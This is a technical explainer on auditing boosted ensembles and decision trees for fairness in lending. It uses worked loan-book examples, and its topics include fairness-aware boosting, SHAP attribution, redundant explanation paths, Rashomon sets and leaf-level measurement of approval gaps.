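In the first loan book, splitting the second tree on group gains almost nothing, although the groups' repayment rates differ by 18 points. In the other loan book, the gain from splitting on group rises from zero to 0.017, while the gain from splitting on home ownership falls almost to zero. Group membership could be the second tree's root there, even though the groups repay equally often.

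To recompute a split's gain, the auditor therefore needs the weights from that round. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, give them in a convenient form. With *y*ᵢ equal to +1 or −1, and *F*ₜ₋₁ the sum of the trees before round *t*, AdaBoost's weights are

$$q_i^t\propto e^{-y_iF_{t-1}(x_i)}$$

Anyone with the training data and the trees in order can rebuild them.

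Gradient boosting has the same effect through residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the current predictions. In the second loan book, a first tree that predicts 75% repayment for owners and 45% for others leaves an average residual of −9 points in group A and +9 in group B. Gradient boosting usually adds only a fraction of each tree's prediction, such as a tenth, so most of the original error remains for the next tree, which may well have the same root. Ten trees in a row with home ownership at the root could therefore result simply from how little of each tree was added.

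The weight, or leverage, of later trees also varies between methods. In the fair density boosting of Soen and colleagues, leverage shrinks each round, so the first trees deserve most of the attention. In AdaBoost, a later tree can have higher leverage than an earlier one.

### Learners that change what each tree sees

Fairness-aware boosting makes the trees even harder to interpret individually. AdaFair, developed by Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, compares the groups' error rates after each round. It then gives extra weight to the people the latest tree misclassified in the group with the higher rate. It does this separately for people with favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

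After the stump on home ownership, the model wrongly refuses 71% of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 13% in group A. AdaFair adds the difference, 0.58, to 1, so the 180 people wrongly refused in group B get 1.58 times the weight they would otherwise have. The model approves 65% of the people in group A who default, compared with 10% in group B, so AdaFair multiplies the weights of the 100 people wrongly approved in group A by an extra 1.54.

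AdaFair measures these gaps for the whole sum of trees so far. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi measured them for only the latest tree instead, unfairness (the sum of both error gaps) was 52 percentage points higher on Adult and 15 points higher on COMPAS. The extra weights also varied widely from round to round, whereas they stabilized under the cumulative version. This suggests that a fair ensemble may need individual trees that look unfair, because they offset errors in the other direction. Removing every suspicious stump could therefore make the model worse.

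*OT-FairBoost* (2026) fits each gradient-boosted tree to an objective that also penalizes differences between the groups' predictions. Here too, a split on a feature associated with sex may be correcting a gap that earlier trees left.

Asiaee and Aryan's method, FairProj, uses two sets of weights. In each round it:

1. computes the ordinary AdaBoost weights;
2. changes them as little as possible until the people with favourable outcomes in each group carry similar total weight;
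3. fits a stump to the changed weights;
4. computes the stump's leverage from the ordinary weights.

In the loan book's first round, requiring exact balance would change the repayment rates used to fit the stump from 69% and 51% to about 66% and 55%. An auditor would need the changed weights to explain the split and the ordinary weights to explain its influence.

The table gives Asiaee and Aryan's results for AdaBoost and for a looser and a tighter balance requirement. The gap is the equal opportunity measure, calculated as a difference between groups instead of a ratio.

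| Dataset and attribute | AdaBoost | FairProj, looser | FairProj, tighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex: accuracy | 85.4% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| Adult, sex: gap | 18.5 points | 4.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Adult, sex: stumps | 100 | 10 | 4.8 on average |
| German Credit, sex: accuracy | 74.5% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| German Credit, sex: gap | 9.7 points | 4.6 points | 6.3 points |
| German Credit, sex: stumps | 100 | 25.7 on average | 17.4 on average |
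| COMPAS, race: accuracy | 66.9% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| COMPAS, race: gap | 18.8 points | 18.8 points | 16.9 points |
| COMPAS, race: stumps | 100 | 100 | 17.3 on average |

FairProj stops when a stump fitted to the balanced weights no longer beats chance on the ordinary weights. On Adult, it stops so early that the whole model has about as many splits as one shallow tree, which makes it much easier to audit. On COMPAS, the looser requirement had no effect.

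Asiaee and Aryan don't promise a fair final model, only balanced training weights. They do prove a bound on training error, based on each stump's edge, which is how far its error falls below 50%. Moving from balanced to ordinary weights can reduce the edge by at most

$$\delta_t=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(w^t\,\|\,q^t)}$$

where KL measures how far the balanced weights *w* are from the ordinary weights *q*. In the run on Adult with the looser requirement, the average edge was 0.133 on the balanced weights and 0.131 on the ordinary ones, while *δ* averaged 0.326. The real cost per stump was therefore tiny, but the bound allowed for a loss larger than the edge itself. The error guarantee requires the edge to exceed *δ*, so it tells us little about this run.

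### Scoring each feature's effect on the gap

A common summary of an ensemble adds up the impurity gain from every split on a feature and averages it over the trees. Little, Lina and Allen (2024), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores for Interpreting Decision Trees*, adapt this to fairness. For feature *j*, their score is

$$\sum_{t\text{ splits on }j} w_t\bigl[\mathrm{Bias}(\mathrm{lev}(t))-\mathrm{Bias}(c(t))\bigr]$$

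Here *w*ₜ is the share of cases that reach node *t*, *c*(*t*) is the pair of nodes below it, and lev(*t*) is the node and its sibling from the same split. Bias is the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions, where each node predicts its own share of favourable outcomes. Little and colleagues include the sibling because everyone in a single node gets the same prediction, so a node alone has no bias. A negative score is meant to show that a feature makes the predictions less fair.

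In the original loan tree, the bias after splitting on home ownership is 0.18, so home ownership scores −0.18. This differs from the actual approval gap of 60 points because the score uses predicted repayment rates and leaves out the approval threshold. Little and colleagues chose those rates because a split can separate the groups even when both leaves give the same yes-or-no answer.

The root has no sibling, and its starting bias is zero by definition, so a root split can never score above zero. In a model made of stumps, every split is a root split, so the score can never show that a feature improves fairness.

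Further down the tree, the score can have the wrong sign. Suppose that among non-owners, the 100 people in group A repay at 55% and the 400 in group B at 42.5%. The tree splits them by group and approves only group A. The bias falls from 0.18 at the level above to 0.125 below the split, so group membership scores 0.5 × 0.055, or about +0.03. Yet the split widens the approval gap from 60 points to 80 and the whole tree's gap in predicted repayment from 18 points to 22. The score compares a bias among all applicants with a bias among non-owners only, and the two need not change in the same direction.

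Averaging over trees can also overstate the effect of group membership. In the three-stump model, the two splits on group cancel, but both would add to the measured effect because taking absolute values removes their direction.

Little and colleagues' tests were more encouraging. In simulations with 12 features, the scores had the expected signs for single trees, boosted models and random forests. On Adult, being married contributed most to both accuracy and bias in a random forest. On COMPAS, having more than three prior offences contributed most. Removing the one or two features with the most negative scores generally reduced the gap, although this made little difference on Adult, probably because other columns carried similar information. The scores seem useful for deciding which features to investigate first, but an auditor should confirm each score by changing or removing the feature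 and measuring the result.

*Fair MP-BOOST* (Little and Allen, 2024) uses these scores during training. It fits each tree to a small random sample of cases and features. By default, it takes the square root of the number available of each, which on Adult means about 220 people and three or four of the 14 attributes. After each round, it raises the chance of choosing features that improved accuracy or fairness, with a setting that balances the two.

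On the Adult dataset, ordinary gradient boosting had an accuracy of 0.85 and a fairness score of 0.83, where higher is fairer. Fair MP-Boost reached 0.86 accuracy and 0.87 fairness when it put most weight on accuracy, and 0.80 and 0.94 when it put most weight on fairness. An existing method that trains against an adversary came close to the second result, with 0.81 and 0.92.

The method's average sampling probabilities give a readable summary of the model. When fairness had priority, the method chose "married" less often and capital gain and years of education more often. The absence of "married" from any one tree would mean very little, because most trees could not have split on it.

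### Shapley values and the order of the splits

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, keep the direction of each effect and add up across trees. In the three-stump example, the contributions from two opposite splits on group would correctly cancel. Shapley values can also be calculated from the curves and tables described earlier. Yang and colleagues show that a feature's Shapley value is its own curve plus half of every two-feature table it belongs to, a third of every three-feature table, and so on.

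However, Shapley values can depend on how a program computes them. TreeSHAP, the best-known method for trees, has two versions. When a feature is missing from the set under consideration, the path-dependent version follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by the share of training cases on each side. This makes the values depend on the order of the splits.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) gives an example of two trees that make the same prediction for every case. The first tests feature 2 at the root and then feature 1 on one side. The second tests feature 1 at the root and then feature 2 on both sides. The two root splits reduce impurity by almost the same amount, so a learner could easily produce either tree. For one region containing 27% of the cases, the Shapley values are as follows.

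| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, first tree | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, second tree | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Interventional version, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

If feature 1 were sex, the first tree would make it look like the main reason for these people's low scores and the second would not. The interventional version avoids this by filling in missing features with values from other people in a background dataset, so its attributions depend only on the model's predictions and that dataset. TreeSHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background cases. A larger set gives more accurate values but takes longer. An auditor should use this version and report which people were in the background set.

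### Condensing the ensemble into one model

The ensemble can sometimes be replaced with one small model that makes exactly the same decisions and is far easier to understand. In the three-stump example where the splits on group add up, the whole model is equivalent to a single split on group.

Bassan and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can turn every ensemble of trees into an equivalent single tree. In Naik and colleagues' experiments, one baseline merged all the trees exactly into a single diagram that stores identical parts only once. It finished just 153 of the 3,194 problems within the limits of half an hour and four gigabytes of memory.

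A surrogate tree is the usual approximation. The auditor runs the boosted model on many cases and fits one tree to its predictions. Little and colleagues did this for boosted models on Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset, and the most important features had similar fairness scores in the surrogate and the original. They let the surrogate grow fully to match the boosted model closely on the training data. Such a tree can be far too large to read, which makes it more useful for computing scores than for inspection.

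For boosted trees of depth three or less, the auditor can use the exact curves and tables and drop those with the smallest effects, as Yang and colleagues suggest. This shortens the model without forcing it into the shape of a tree. But a small effect of sex can still decide cases close to the threshold, and pruning by size could hide it. The auditor should therefore keep the sensitive attribute's curve and every table that includes the attribute, however small their effects.

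## Why a tree can mislead as an explanation

An auditor can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the lender's model even if it is one small tree, with no ensemble to condense. For example, the auditor might treat every test on an applicant's path as a reason for the decision.

### Tests that made no difference

Take this tree:

```
in group A?   (root)
   yes -> approve
   no  -> income above 40,000?
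             yes -> approve
             no  -> refuse
```

An applicant from group B who earns 50,000 goes through both tests and gets the loan. The path is "not in group A, income above 40,000". But the tree approves everyone with that income, whatever their group, so the first test has no effect on this applicant's result.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, start from an example with the same structure. Two yes-or-no features determine the answer, which is 1 if either feature is 1:

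$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\lor x_2$$

If *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, the tree's path contains both values, although *x*₂ = 1 guarantees the answer by itself. Izza and colleagues compare each path with a minimal sufficient explanation, which is a set of the person's feature values that meets two conditions:

- The values guarantee the model's answer, whatever the other features are.
- If any value is left out, the rest no longer guarantee it.

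A path always meets the first condition, and it is redundant if it fails the second. "Minimal" here means only that nothing can be left out, so a different explanation of the same decision may be shorter.

The table applies this to four applicants.

| Applicant | Features on the path | Minimal explanations | Would changing the group alone change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, earns 50,000 | Group | "Group A"; "income above 40,000" | No |
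| Group A, earns 30,000 | Group | "Group A" | Yes |
| Group B, earns 50,000 | Group, income | "Income above 40,000" | No |
| Group B, earns 30,000 | Group, income | "Group B and income of 40,000 or less" | Yes |

Group membership is on every path because it is the root, but it made a difference to only two of the four applicants. An auditor who finds race on someone's path therefore still has to check whether it affected that person's outcome. But if no test on the path uses race, changing the entry for race can't change the decision, because the person stays on the same path.

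The first row shows that one minimal explanation may not be enough either. "Group A" is a correct explanation for that applicant, who would have got the loan whatever their group. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses a known duality between minimal sufficient explanations and contrastive ones, which list what could change the decision. It follows that changing the group alone can reverse a decision exactly when the group appears in every minimal explanation of that decision.

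Izza and colleagues mostly restrict explanations to the features on the path, so that each explanation holds for everyone who reaches the same leaf. Under that restriction, the first applicant's explanation would be only "group A". An auditor investigating one person's outcome should allow the explanation to use any feature.

### How common redundant tests are

In their 2020 experiments, Izza and colleagues fitted trees to 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. The Interpretable AI trees had a maximum depth of six, while the ITI trees were pruned but could grow much deeper. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. The table shows five datasets about income, credit or crime. "Unneeded" is the average share of a redundant path that a minimal explanation leaves out.

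| Dataset | Interpretable AI: redundant paths | Unneeded | ITI: redundant paths | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% of 42 | 25% | 75% of 255 | 22% |
| COMPAS | 17% of 39 | 17% | 66% of 92 | 27% |
| German Credit | 38% of 13 | 29% | 46% of 50 | 22% |
| Lending | 73% of 23 | 25% | 69% of 254 | 25% |
| Recidivism | 28% of 53 | 18% | 53% of 306 | 16% |

Redundant paths in the ITI tree for Adult cover 91% of all possible combinations of feature values. The share of people they cover may be different, since many combinations are rare or impossible.

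The COMPAS trees in the table were right about only 34% and 37% of test cases, so they are poor examples. The 2022 work also examines a much smaller COMPAS tree, with five leaves and 67% accuracy, from a program that searches for the best sparse tree. Three of the tree's five paths are redundant.

Even small trees can have redundant paths. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one has at least one redundant path. Eight of them have only two splits. Any tree with two possible answers and two splits on different yes-or-no features must have a redundant path. The lower split must lead to different answers, or it would be pointless, so one of its leaves gives the same answer as the leaf directly below the root. The root test therefore makes no difference to the answer for anyone who reaches that lower leaf.

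Even a well-built tree can have redundant paths, because a test that is unnecessary for explaining one person's result may be needed for other people. Izza and colleagues prove that redundancy can be unavoidable even in the smallest possible tree. If the answer is yes exactly when at least one of *m* features is yes, any tree that classifies every case correctly has a path to yes that tests all *m* features, although the one feature that is yes is enough to explain the answer.

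### Computing a minimal explanation

The remedy is to remove tests from the path one at a time and check whether the answer could change. Suppose a tree approves anyone who has both a home and a long-held job, or both savings and a guarantor. It tests for them in that order. One applicant has a home, savings and a guarantor but no long-held job, and the path to approval contains all four features. The algorithm works upwards from the leaf:

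1. Without a guarantor, the applicant would reach a refusal, so the guarantor stays in the explanation.
2. Without savings, the applicant would also reach a refusal, so savings stay.
3. With a long-held job, the applicant would still get the loan, so the job drops out.
4. With no home, and with or without the job, savings and a guarantor still lead to approval, so the home drops out too.

The explanation is "savings and a guarantor". Once the algorithm removes a feature, it lets that feature take any value in the later steps. This matters when either of two features can be removed but not both, as with group and income for the first applicant in the earlier table. The order of removal then determines which explanation the algorithm returns.

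Removing the redundancy from a whole tree is fast, taking an average of 0.06 seconds for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. Listing every minimal explanation can take much longer because there may be many. In one ITI tree for insurance data, a path of length 10 had 39, each with two to four features. An auditor who cares about only one attribute doesn't need the list and can change that attribute and run the tree again.

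The definition also treats every combination of values as possible, including a husband whose recorded sex is female. Izza and colleagues show how to add rules that exclude such combinations. These rules can shorten explanations, but an auditor should use them carefully. If a rule states that all husbands are male, an explanation that includes "husband" may leave out sex while still depending on it.

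### Two features competing for the root

A correct explanation of one tree may still say little about the data, since a slightly different sample could have produced a tree with different features. Suppose a lender has these records, and most people in the north of the city belong to group A:

| | Applicants | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Own a home, live in the north | 480 | 360 |
| Own a home, live in the south | 20 | 13 |
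| No home, live in the north | 20 | 11 |
| No home, live in the south | 480 | 216 |

Splitting on home ownership gives an impurity gain of 0.0426, compared with 0.0403 for district, so home ownership becomes the root. Within each branch, splitting on district then gains only 0.0008. The chi-squared statistic for each of these splits is about 1, no more than chance would produce, so a learner with a sensible stopping rule stops there and the finished tree does not include district.

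A tree that split on district instead of home ownership would classify 64.2% of applicants correctly, compared with 64.6%, and would make the same decision for 960 of the 1,000. Yet an auditor might search for racial proxies after seeing the split on district but accept the split on home ownership as ordinary lending practice.

The choice between them depends only on the 40 people for whom the two features disagree. With these group sizes, home ownership becomes the root if more of the 20 southern owners repaid than of the 20 northern non-owners. If three of the 13 southern owners who repaid had defaulted, district would have become the root. Even if the repayment rates in the table are the true ones, a new sample with the same number of people in each row would put district at the root about one time in five.

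The same thing can happen with a sensitive attribute. If the second column recorded race instead of district, one sample would produce a tree that splits on race and another would produce a tree that doesn't.

The easiest check is to look at the competing splits, which are the runners-up at each point in the tree, and their gains. The R package rpart can print these, along with other columns that would send nearly the same people down each branch. For the tree above, the output would show that district was a close second to home ownership and sends 96% of applicants down the same branch.

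Resampling takes more computing. The auditor draws a few hundred random samples from the training data, allowing repeats, refits the tree to each one, and counts how often each feature appears at the root. The counts measure how stable the lender's procedure is. But a feature that is always a close second may never reach the root, so resampling can miss a good alternative.

### Sets of almost equally good trees

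A more thorough check is to list all the trees that do nearly as well as the best one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to do this completely for sparse trees on real datasets. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the Rashomon effect its name, after a film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. Xin and colleagues score each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf:

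$$\mathrm{Obj}(t)=\text{error}(t)+\lambda\times\text{leaves}(t)$$

The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most (1 + *ε*) times the best score. On the lender's data, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the home-ownership tree scores 0.374 and the district tree scores 0.378, about 1% higher. If the home-ownership tree is the best, both trees belong to the set when *ε* is 0.02.

Sets of near-optimal trees can be enormous. With a tolerance of 15% and a small leaf penalty, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees for COMPAS. That count can include several trees that make the same decisions with their tests in a different order. A 15% tolerance is also generous, since if the best score is 0.35, it admits trees that make about five more errors per 100 people.

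Xin and colleagues also examined what happens when some data are missing. After they removed 1% of the people from a survey about restaurant coupons, a different tree could come out best, but trees that had done well on the full data usually still did well. They prove that if *k* of *n* cases are removed, the new best tree was already in the original set, provided that

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{2k}{n\,\mathrm{Obj}(t^*)}$$

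where *t*\* is the original best tree. For a best score of 0.374 and the loss of 1% of cases, *ε* has to be about 5.3%. An auditor with that set has every tree that could become the best after any 1% of the records disappeared.

With the whole set of good trees, an auditor can also find a feature's lowest and highest importance. On COMPAS, features based on the number of prior offences were very important in some trees. In a dataset about bar coupons, how often someone went to bars was the most important feature in every good tree. If the lowest importance of race is zero, at least one good tree doesn't use race, and a lender can't argue that accuracy requires it.

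Resampling is a poor substitute for listing every tree in the set. On one small benchmark, a method that samples trees at random found 488 different trees in 46 seconds, while the complete search found about 100 million. Other methods, which refitted trees to parts of the data, found around 20,000. Most trees from the sampling and refitting methods were not good enough to belong to the set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found a similar problem with linear models, where none of 1,000 randomly sampled models was in the set for German Credit or for a health dataset.

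### Enumerating trees in practice

Listing these trees used to be too slow for many audits. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that finds trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any time and keep the trees found so far. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster approximate method. For each possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds a good tree on each side and discards the split if the result scores too badly.

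On COMPAS, with a maximum tree depth of five and a tolerance of 3%, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for SORTeD and 65 seconds for the 2022 program. On Adult, PRAXIS took four and a half minutes and SORTeD took almost 16 hours, while the 2022 program did not finish. PRAXIS can miss trees when its quick estimate makes a split look worse than it is. In tests against complete lists of trees, it found over 98% of them on average for every dataset, and all of them for COMPAS and Adult.

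These programs need yes-or-no features, so someone first has to split values such as age or income at a few thresholds. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, show that a coarse choice of thresholds can hide many good trees, some important features and some of the people for whom good trees give different predictions. ArborEnum can consider every threshold in the data, and Adult has 27,237 of them. Its exact version took about 39 hours on Adult, and a fast approximation took four minutes. As the program added thresholds, it usually found the important features early but took longer to find all the people with conflicting predictions. An auditor who stops early may therefore have a good list of features but underestimate how many people would get a different decision from another good tree.

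Once the set is available, a program can easily find its fairest tree by calculating the gap between groups for each one. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) shows that this gap can vary widely, with some good models favouring women and others favouring men. Those models were decision diagrams that combine several features in each test, which makes them more flexible than ordinary trees. Requiring simpler diagrams narrowed the range.

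The choice of tolerance can decide whether a fairer model counts as an alternative. In the original loan book, splitting on long-held jobs instead of home ownership closed the approval gap but lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. With the same leaf penalty, the two trees score 0.40 and 0.37, a difference of about 8%. A 10% tolerance includes the tree without a gap, and a 5% tolerance excludes it. The auditor should report the tolerance with the result, and preferably try several.

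Alternative trees don't change what the lender's actual tree did. If it used race to refuse someone, the lender can't excuse that by pointing to a good tree that doesn't use race, or to a worse tree. The alternatives matter when the lender makes a claim about the data, such as that home ownership is the main predictor of repayment or that no fair model would be accurate enough.

### Features that matter only together

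Greedy learners can also miss a strong pattern completely. Suppose half the applicants in each group apply online and half at a branch, with 250 people in each combination. These are their repayment rates:

| | Online | At a branch |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 30% |
| Group B | 30% | 90% |

Repayment is 60% in both groups and among both online and branch applicants, so splitting on either feature alone gains nothing. A learner that requires some gain before it splits will stop immediately and approve everyone, which is right 60% of the time. If it split on one feature anyway, splitting on the other would then gain 0.18 in each branch of the tree and raise accuracy to 80%.

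This pattern is called exclusive-or because the better rate goes to people who are in group B or apply online, but not both.

In an earlier loan book, group membership also had no gain at the root, but home ownership did, so the learner split on home ownership first and then found the group differences in the branches below. Here neither feature has any gain at the root, so the learner has no basis for a first split.

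A learner that doesn't require a minimum gain to split may still find the pattern by luck. If the data have 12 other yes-or-no columns, all meaningless, chance determines the root, and one of the two useful features will be the root about one time in seven. The other useful feature then appears directly below it with a very large gain. A split with almost no gain followed by one with a large gain is therefore a sign that two features work together.

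If the lender's model is the tree that approves everyone, the auditor can correctly report that it doesn't use group membership. A tree can mislead when it is used to describe a different model. Suppose a neural network approves group A online and group B at a branch, and refuses everyone else. Changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision. But the network approves half of each group and half of the applicants through each channel, so a greedy surrogate tree fitted to its decisions would find no useful first split and could miss the direct use of group membership.

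Adding more stumps would not help. A model made of stumps gives each applicant one number for group and one for channel, then adds them. The scores for "group A online" and "group B at a branch" have the same total as the scores for the other two combinations, because both pairs use the same four numbers. The first two scores therefore can't both be positive while the other two are both negative.

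Effects rarely cancel this exactly in real data. If 70% of each group applied online, group A would repay at 72% and group B at 48%, and splitting on group would gain 0.029. Partial cancellation can still make an important feature look weak. The artificial benchmark MONK-2 illustrates the problem because its label depends on whether exactly two of six features have a particular value. Among the published trees that Izza and colleagues examined, a greedy CART tree with 31 nodes had 69% accuracy on MONK-2, while a tree from an optimal search had 17 nodes and 73% accuracy.

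The auditor can look for such effects by tabulating outcomes for the sensitive attribute together with each of the other features. For sex in the Adult dataset, that takes 13 tables. Checking sex with every pair of other features takes another 78, and some of those will show differences by chance, so the auditor should confirm any finding on new cases.

Some learners look further ahead, such as LicketySPLIT, which PRAXIS adapts for its quick estimates. It scores each possible split by greedily completing the tree on both sides. In the example, it would try splitting on group, find the large gain from then splitting on channel, and keep both splits. It could still miss a pattern that appears only when three features are combined. A complete search avoids the problem up to its depth limit because it does not rely on the gain from any single split.

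### Association and cause

Even a stable split that every good tree shares shows only an association in the training data. In the earlier loan book, owners repay at 75% and non-owners at 45%. Suppose repayment actually depends on savings, which the lender never recorded. People with savings repay at 85% and people without them at 35%, whether or not they own a home. If 80% of owners and 20% of non-owners have savings, the repayment rates for owners and non-owners are exactly 75% and 45%.

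The tree splits on home ownership and predicts repayment reasonably well. Giving someone a home without changing their savings would change the model's decision, because home ownership is the tree's only test, but it would not make them more likely to repay. A feature can therefore cause the model's decision without causing the outcome the model predicts.

The way the lender collected the data can also create a split. Suppose half the applicants in each group have savings, so both groups would repay at 60%. In the past, the lender accepted anyone from group A but only group B applicants who had savings. Its records show repayment rates of 60% for group A and 85% for group B. A tree fitted to those records could split on group and make group B look safer, when the difference came from the lender's stricter treatment of group B.

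If changing only an applicant's race in a model's input doesn't change the decision, race had no direct effect on it. Race may still have affected the applicant's chances through other features, such as home ownership if banks once refused mortgages to one group.

Xin and colleagues suggest choosing, from the Rashomon set, a tree that fits what people already believe about causes. This can help a lender avoid a tree that makes no sense, but a tree's accuracy can't show whether those beliefs are right. To find out whether owning a home makes people more likely to repay, researchers would need an experiment or a comparison in which some people became owners for reasons unrelated to their finances.

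## What reading the splits cannot replace: measured disparities

An auditor who reads every split correctly still has to count the model's decisions for each group. In the original loan book, a tree that split only on home ownership approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B without using group membership. Conversely, splitting on a sensitive attribute can make a model treat groups more alike.

### A tree that splits on age to correct another model

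Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, start with a model that nobody can open or retrain. They fit a tree, called an α-tree, that adjusts the model's predicted probabilities. Each leaf holds a number α. If the original model gives someone a probability *η*, the corrected probability is

$$\eta_f=\frac{\eta^{\alpha}}{\eta^{\alpha}+(1-\eta)^{\alpha}}$$

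This raises the odds to the power α, so a leaf with α = 1 leaves the prediction unchanged. A 90% prediction has odds of 9 to 1. With α = ½ the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. With α = 2 they become 81 to 1, about 99%, and with α = −1 they become 1 to 9, or 10%.

If a lender approves everyone whose prediction is above 50%, a positive α never changes a decision, because it leaves every prediction on the same side of 50%. An auditor reading that lender's α-tree should look first for leaves where α is zero or negative.

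Soen and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented hiring task. Every applicant has a 70% chance of being a correct hire, but the original model's predictions depend on age and on a meaningless feature. The α-tree lowers the log loss for the worst-treated age group from 1.09 to 0.62. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Predicting 24% for everyone in that group would give a loss of about 1.09, and predicting exactly 70% would give 0.61, so the correction removes nearly all the avoidable error. Changing 24% to 70% requires an α of about −0.74.

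The α-tree begins with a split on the sensitive attribute, and a separate subtree then grows for each group. This lets the learner correct one group's predictions without disturbing another's. To set α at a leaf, the learner computes how well the original model agrees with the outcomes there:

$$e=\frac1B\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right],\qquad \alpha=\frac1B\ln\frac{1+e}{1-e}$$

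Here *y* is +1 or −1 and *B* is a cap on the log-odds of the model's predictions. The agreement *e* is near 1 where the model is confident and right, and near −1 where it is confident and wrong. With *B* = 1, an agreement of 0.5 gives α ≈ 1.1. An agreement of zero gives α = 0, which turns every prediction into 50%. The learner chooses splits that reduce the entropy of (1 + *e*)/2, just as an ordinary tree reduces the entropy of the outcomes.

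Soen and colleagues describe an α-tree for a bank marketing dataset with two age groups. One group's subtree is much smaller than the other's, and many splits are on education. They suggest that such patterns could help people scrutinise the original model. The corrected model uses age directly, so an auditor who checks only for direct use would object to it. But the α-tree alone doesn't show whether the correction helps or harms either group, because that depends on the original model's predictions.

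The main experiment used 2015 census survey data on the incomes of 187,475 Californians, with age divided at 25. The original model was a random forest of 50 trees. Soen and colleagues tried setting α cautiously, with the formula above, and more boldly, which makes larger corrections.

Both versions gave the worst-off group a lower loss than the forest did, and a lower loss than a rival method that minimises it directly during training, although the rival sometimes did better with three age groups. The cautious version had the smallest equal-opportunity gap of all the methods tested but lost some accuracy, while the bolder version did badly on both the gap and accuracy. For equal rates of favourable predictions, the cautious version was roughly level with existing methods but lost a lot of accuracy.

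The cap may explain part of the first result. With *B* = 1, it kept the forest's predictions between 27% and 73%, which made the forest itself worse. Only the bolder correction still had a lower loss for the worst-off group than a forest whose predictions could range from about 5% to 95%. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, the correction did not reduce that loss. It slightly improved equal opportunity, but accuracy fell sharply.

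Soen and colleagues also tested a version without the sensitive attribute. They first fitted a tree of depth up to eight to predict each person's age group from other features, then grew the corrections below its leaves. On the Californian data this still reduced the worst group's loss, though less reliably. The resulting tree has no split on age, but its upper part is a deliberate proxy for age. An auditor who reads only the structure could approve the first version's purpose and miss the same purpose in the second, or could reject both. In either case, the auditor would not learn which version produces the smaller gap.

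### Counting decisions leaf by leaf

In a single tree, each person reaches exactly one leaf, so an auditor can trace the approval gap to particular leaves. van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees*, write the gap as a sum. A leaf that refuses people contributes zero. A leaf *n* that approves them contributes

$$I_n=\frac{N_{n,A}}{N_A}-\frac{N_{n,B}}{N_B}$$

where *N* counts people from each group, in the leaf or overall. Suppose the lender with the home-ownership tree also starts to approve non-owners who have paid their rent on time for two years:

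| Leaf | Decision | Group A | Group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | Approve | 400 | 100 | +60 points |
| No home, rent paid on time | Approve | 50 | 300 | −50 points |
| No home, no such record | Refuse | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone approved | | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 | +10 points |

Among non-owners, 75% of group B and 50% of group A have the rent record, so the second split also separates the groups. If an auditor persuaded the lender to remove the split for that reason, the gap would rise from 10 points to 60.

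With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap is about four points. Contributions from small leaves have a much larger margin of error relative to their size. To measure equal opportunity, the auditor would make the same calculation using only the people who repaid. That is harder because a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

In a boosted model the approval gap doesn't divide up this way, but the gap in average scores does:

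$$\mathbb{E}[F\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[F\mid B]=\sum_t \alpha_t\bigl(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid B]\bigr)$$

The auditor can list each tree's contribution to the score gap, weighted by αₜ, and see which trees widen the gap and which narrow it. To measure the approval gap, the auditor still has to run the whole model and count the approvals in each group.

*FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025) grows a tree specifically to find gaps between groups' outcomes. It borrows from uplift modelling, which marketers use to find the customers whose behaviour a promotion changes most. FairUDT treats the favoured group as if it had received the promotion and the deprived group as if it hadn't. It then chooses splits that maximise the difference between the two groups' outcomes, so its leaves describe the people for whom group membership is most strongly associated with the outcome.

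Scoring splits by the difference between groups' rates can find patterns that an ordinary tree misses. In the earlier exclusive-or example, splitting on channel gives no impurity gain but leaves a 60-point gap between the groups on each side. If the score is the squared difference between the groups' rates, averaged over the two sides, the same split raises it from 0 to 0.36. An auditor can use a lender's decisions as the outcome in place of repayment and look for the applicants whom the lender treats most unequally.

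Zahid and colleagues then change the recorded outcomes of some people in leaves where the gap exceeds a threshold, and train other models on the altered data. They report an acceptable balance between accuracy and discrimination on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with the strongest results on the last two.

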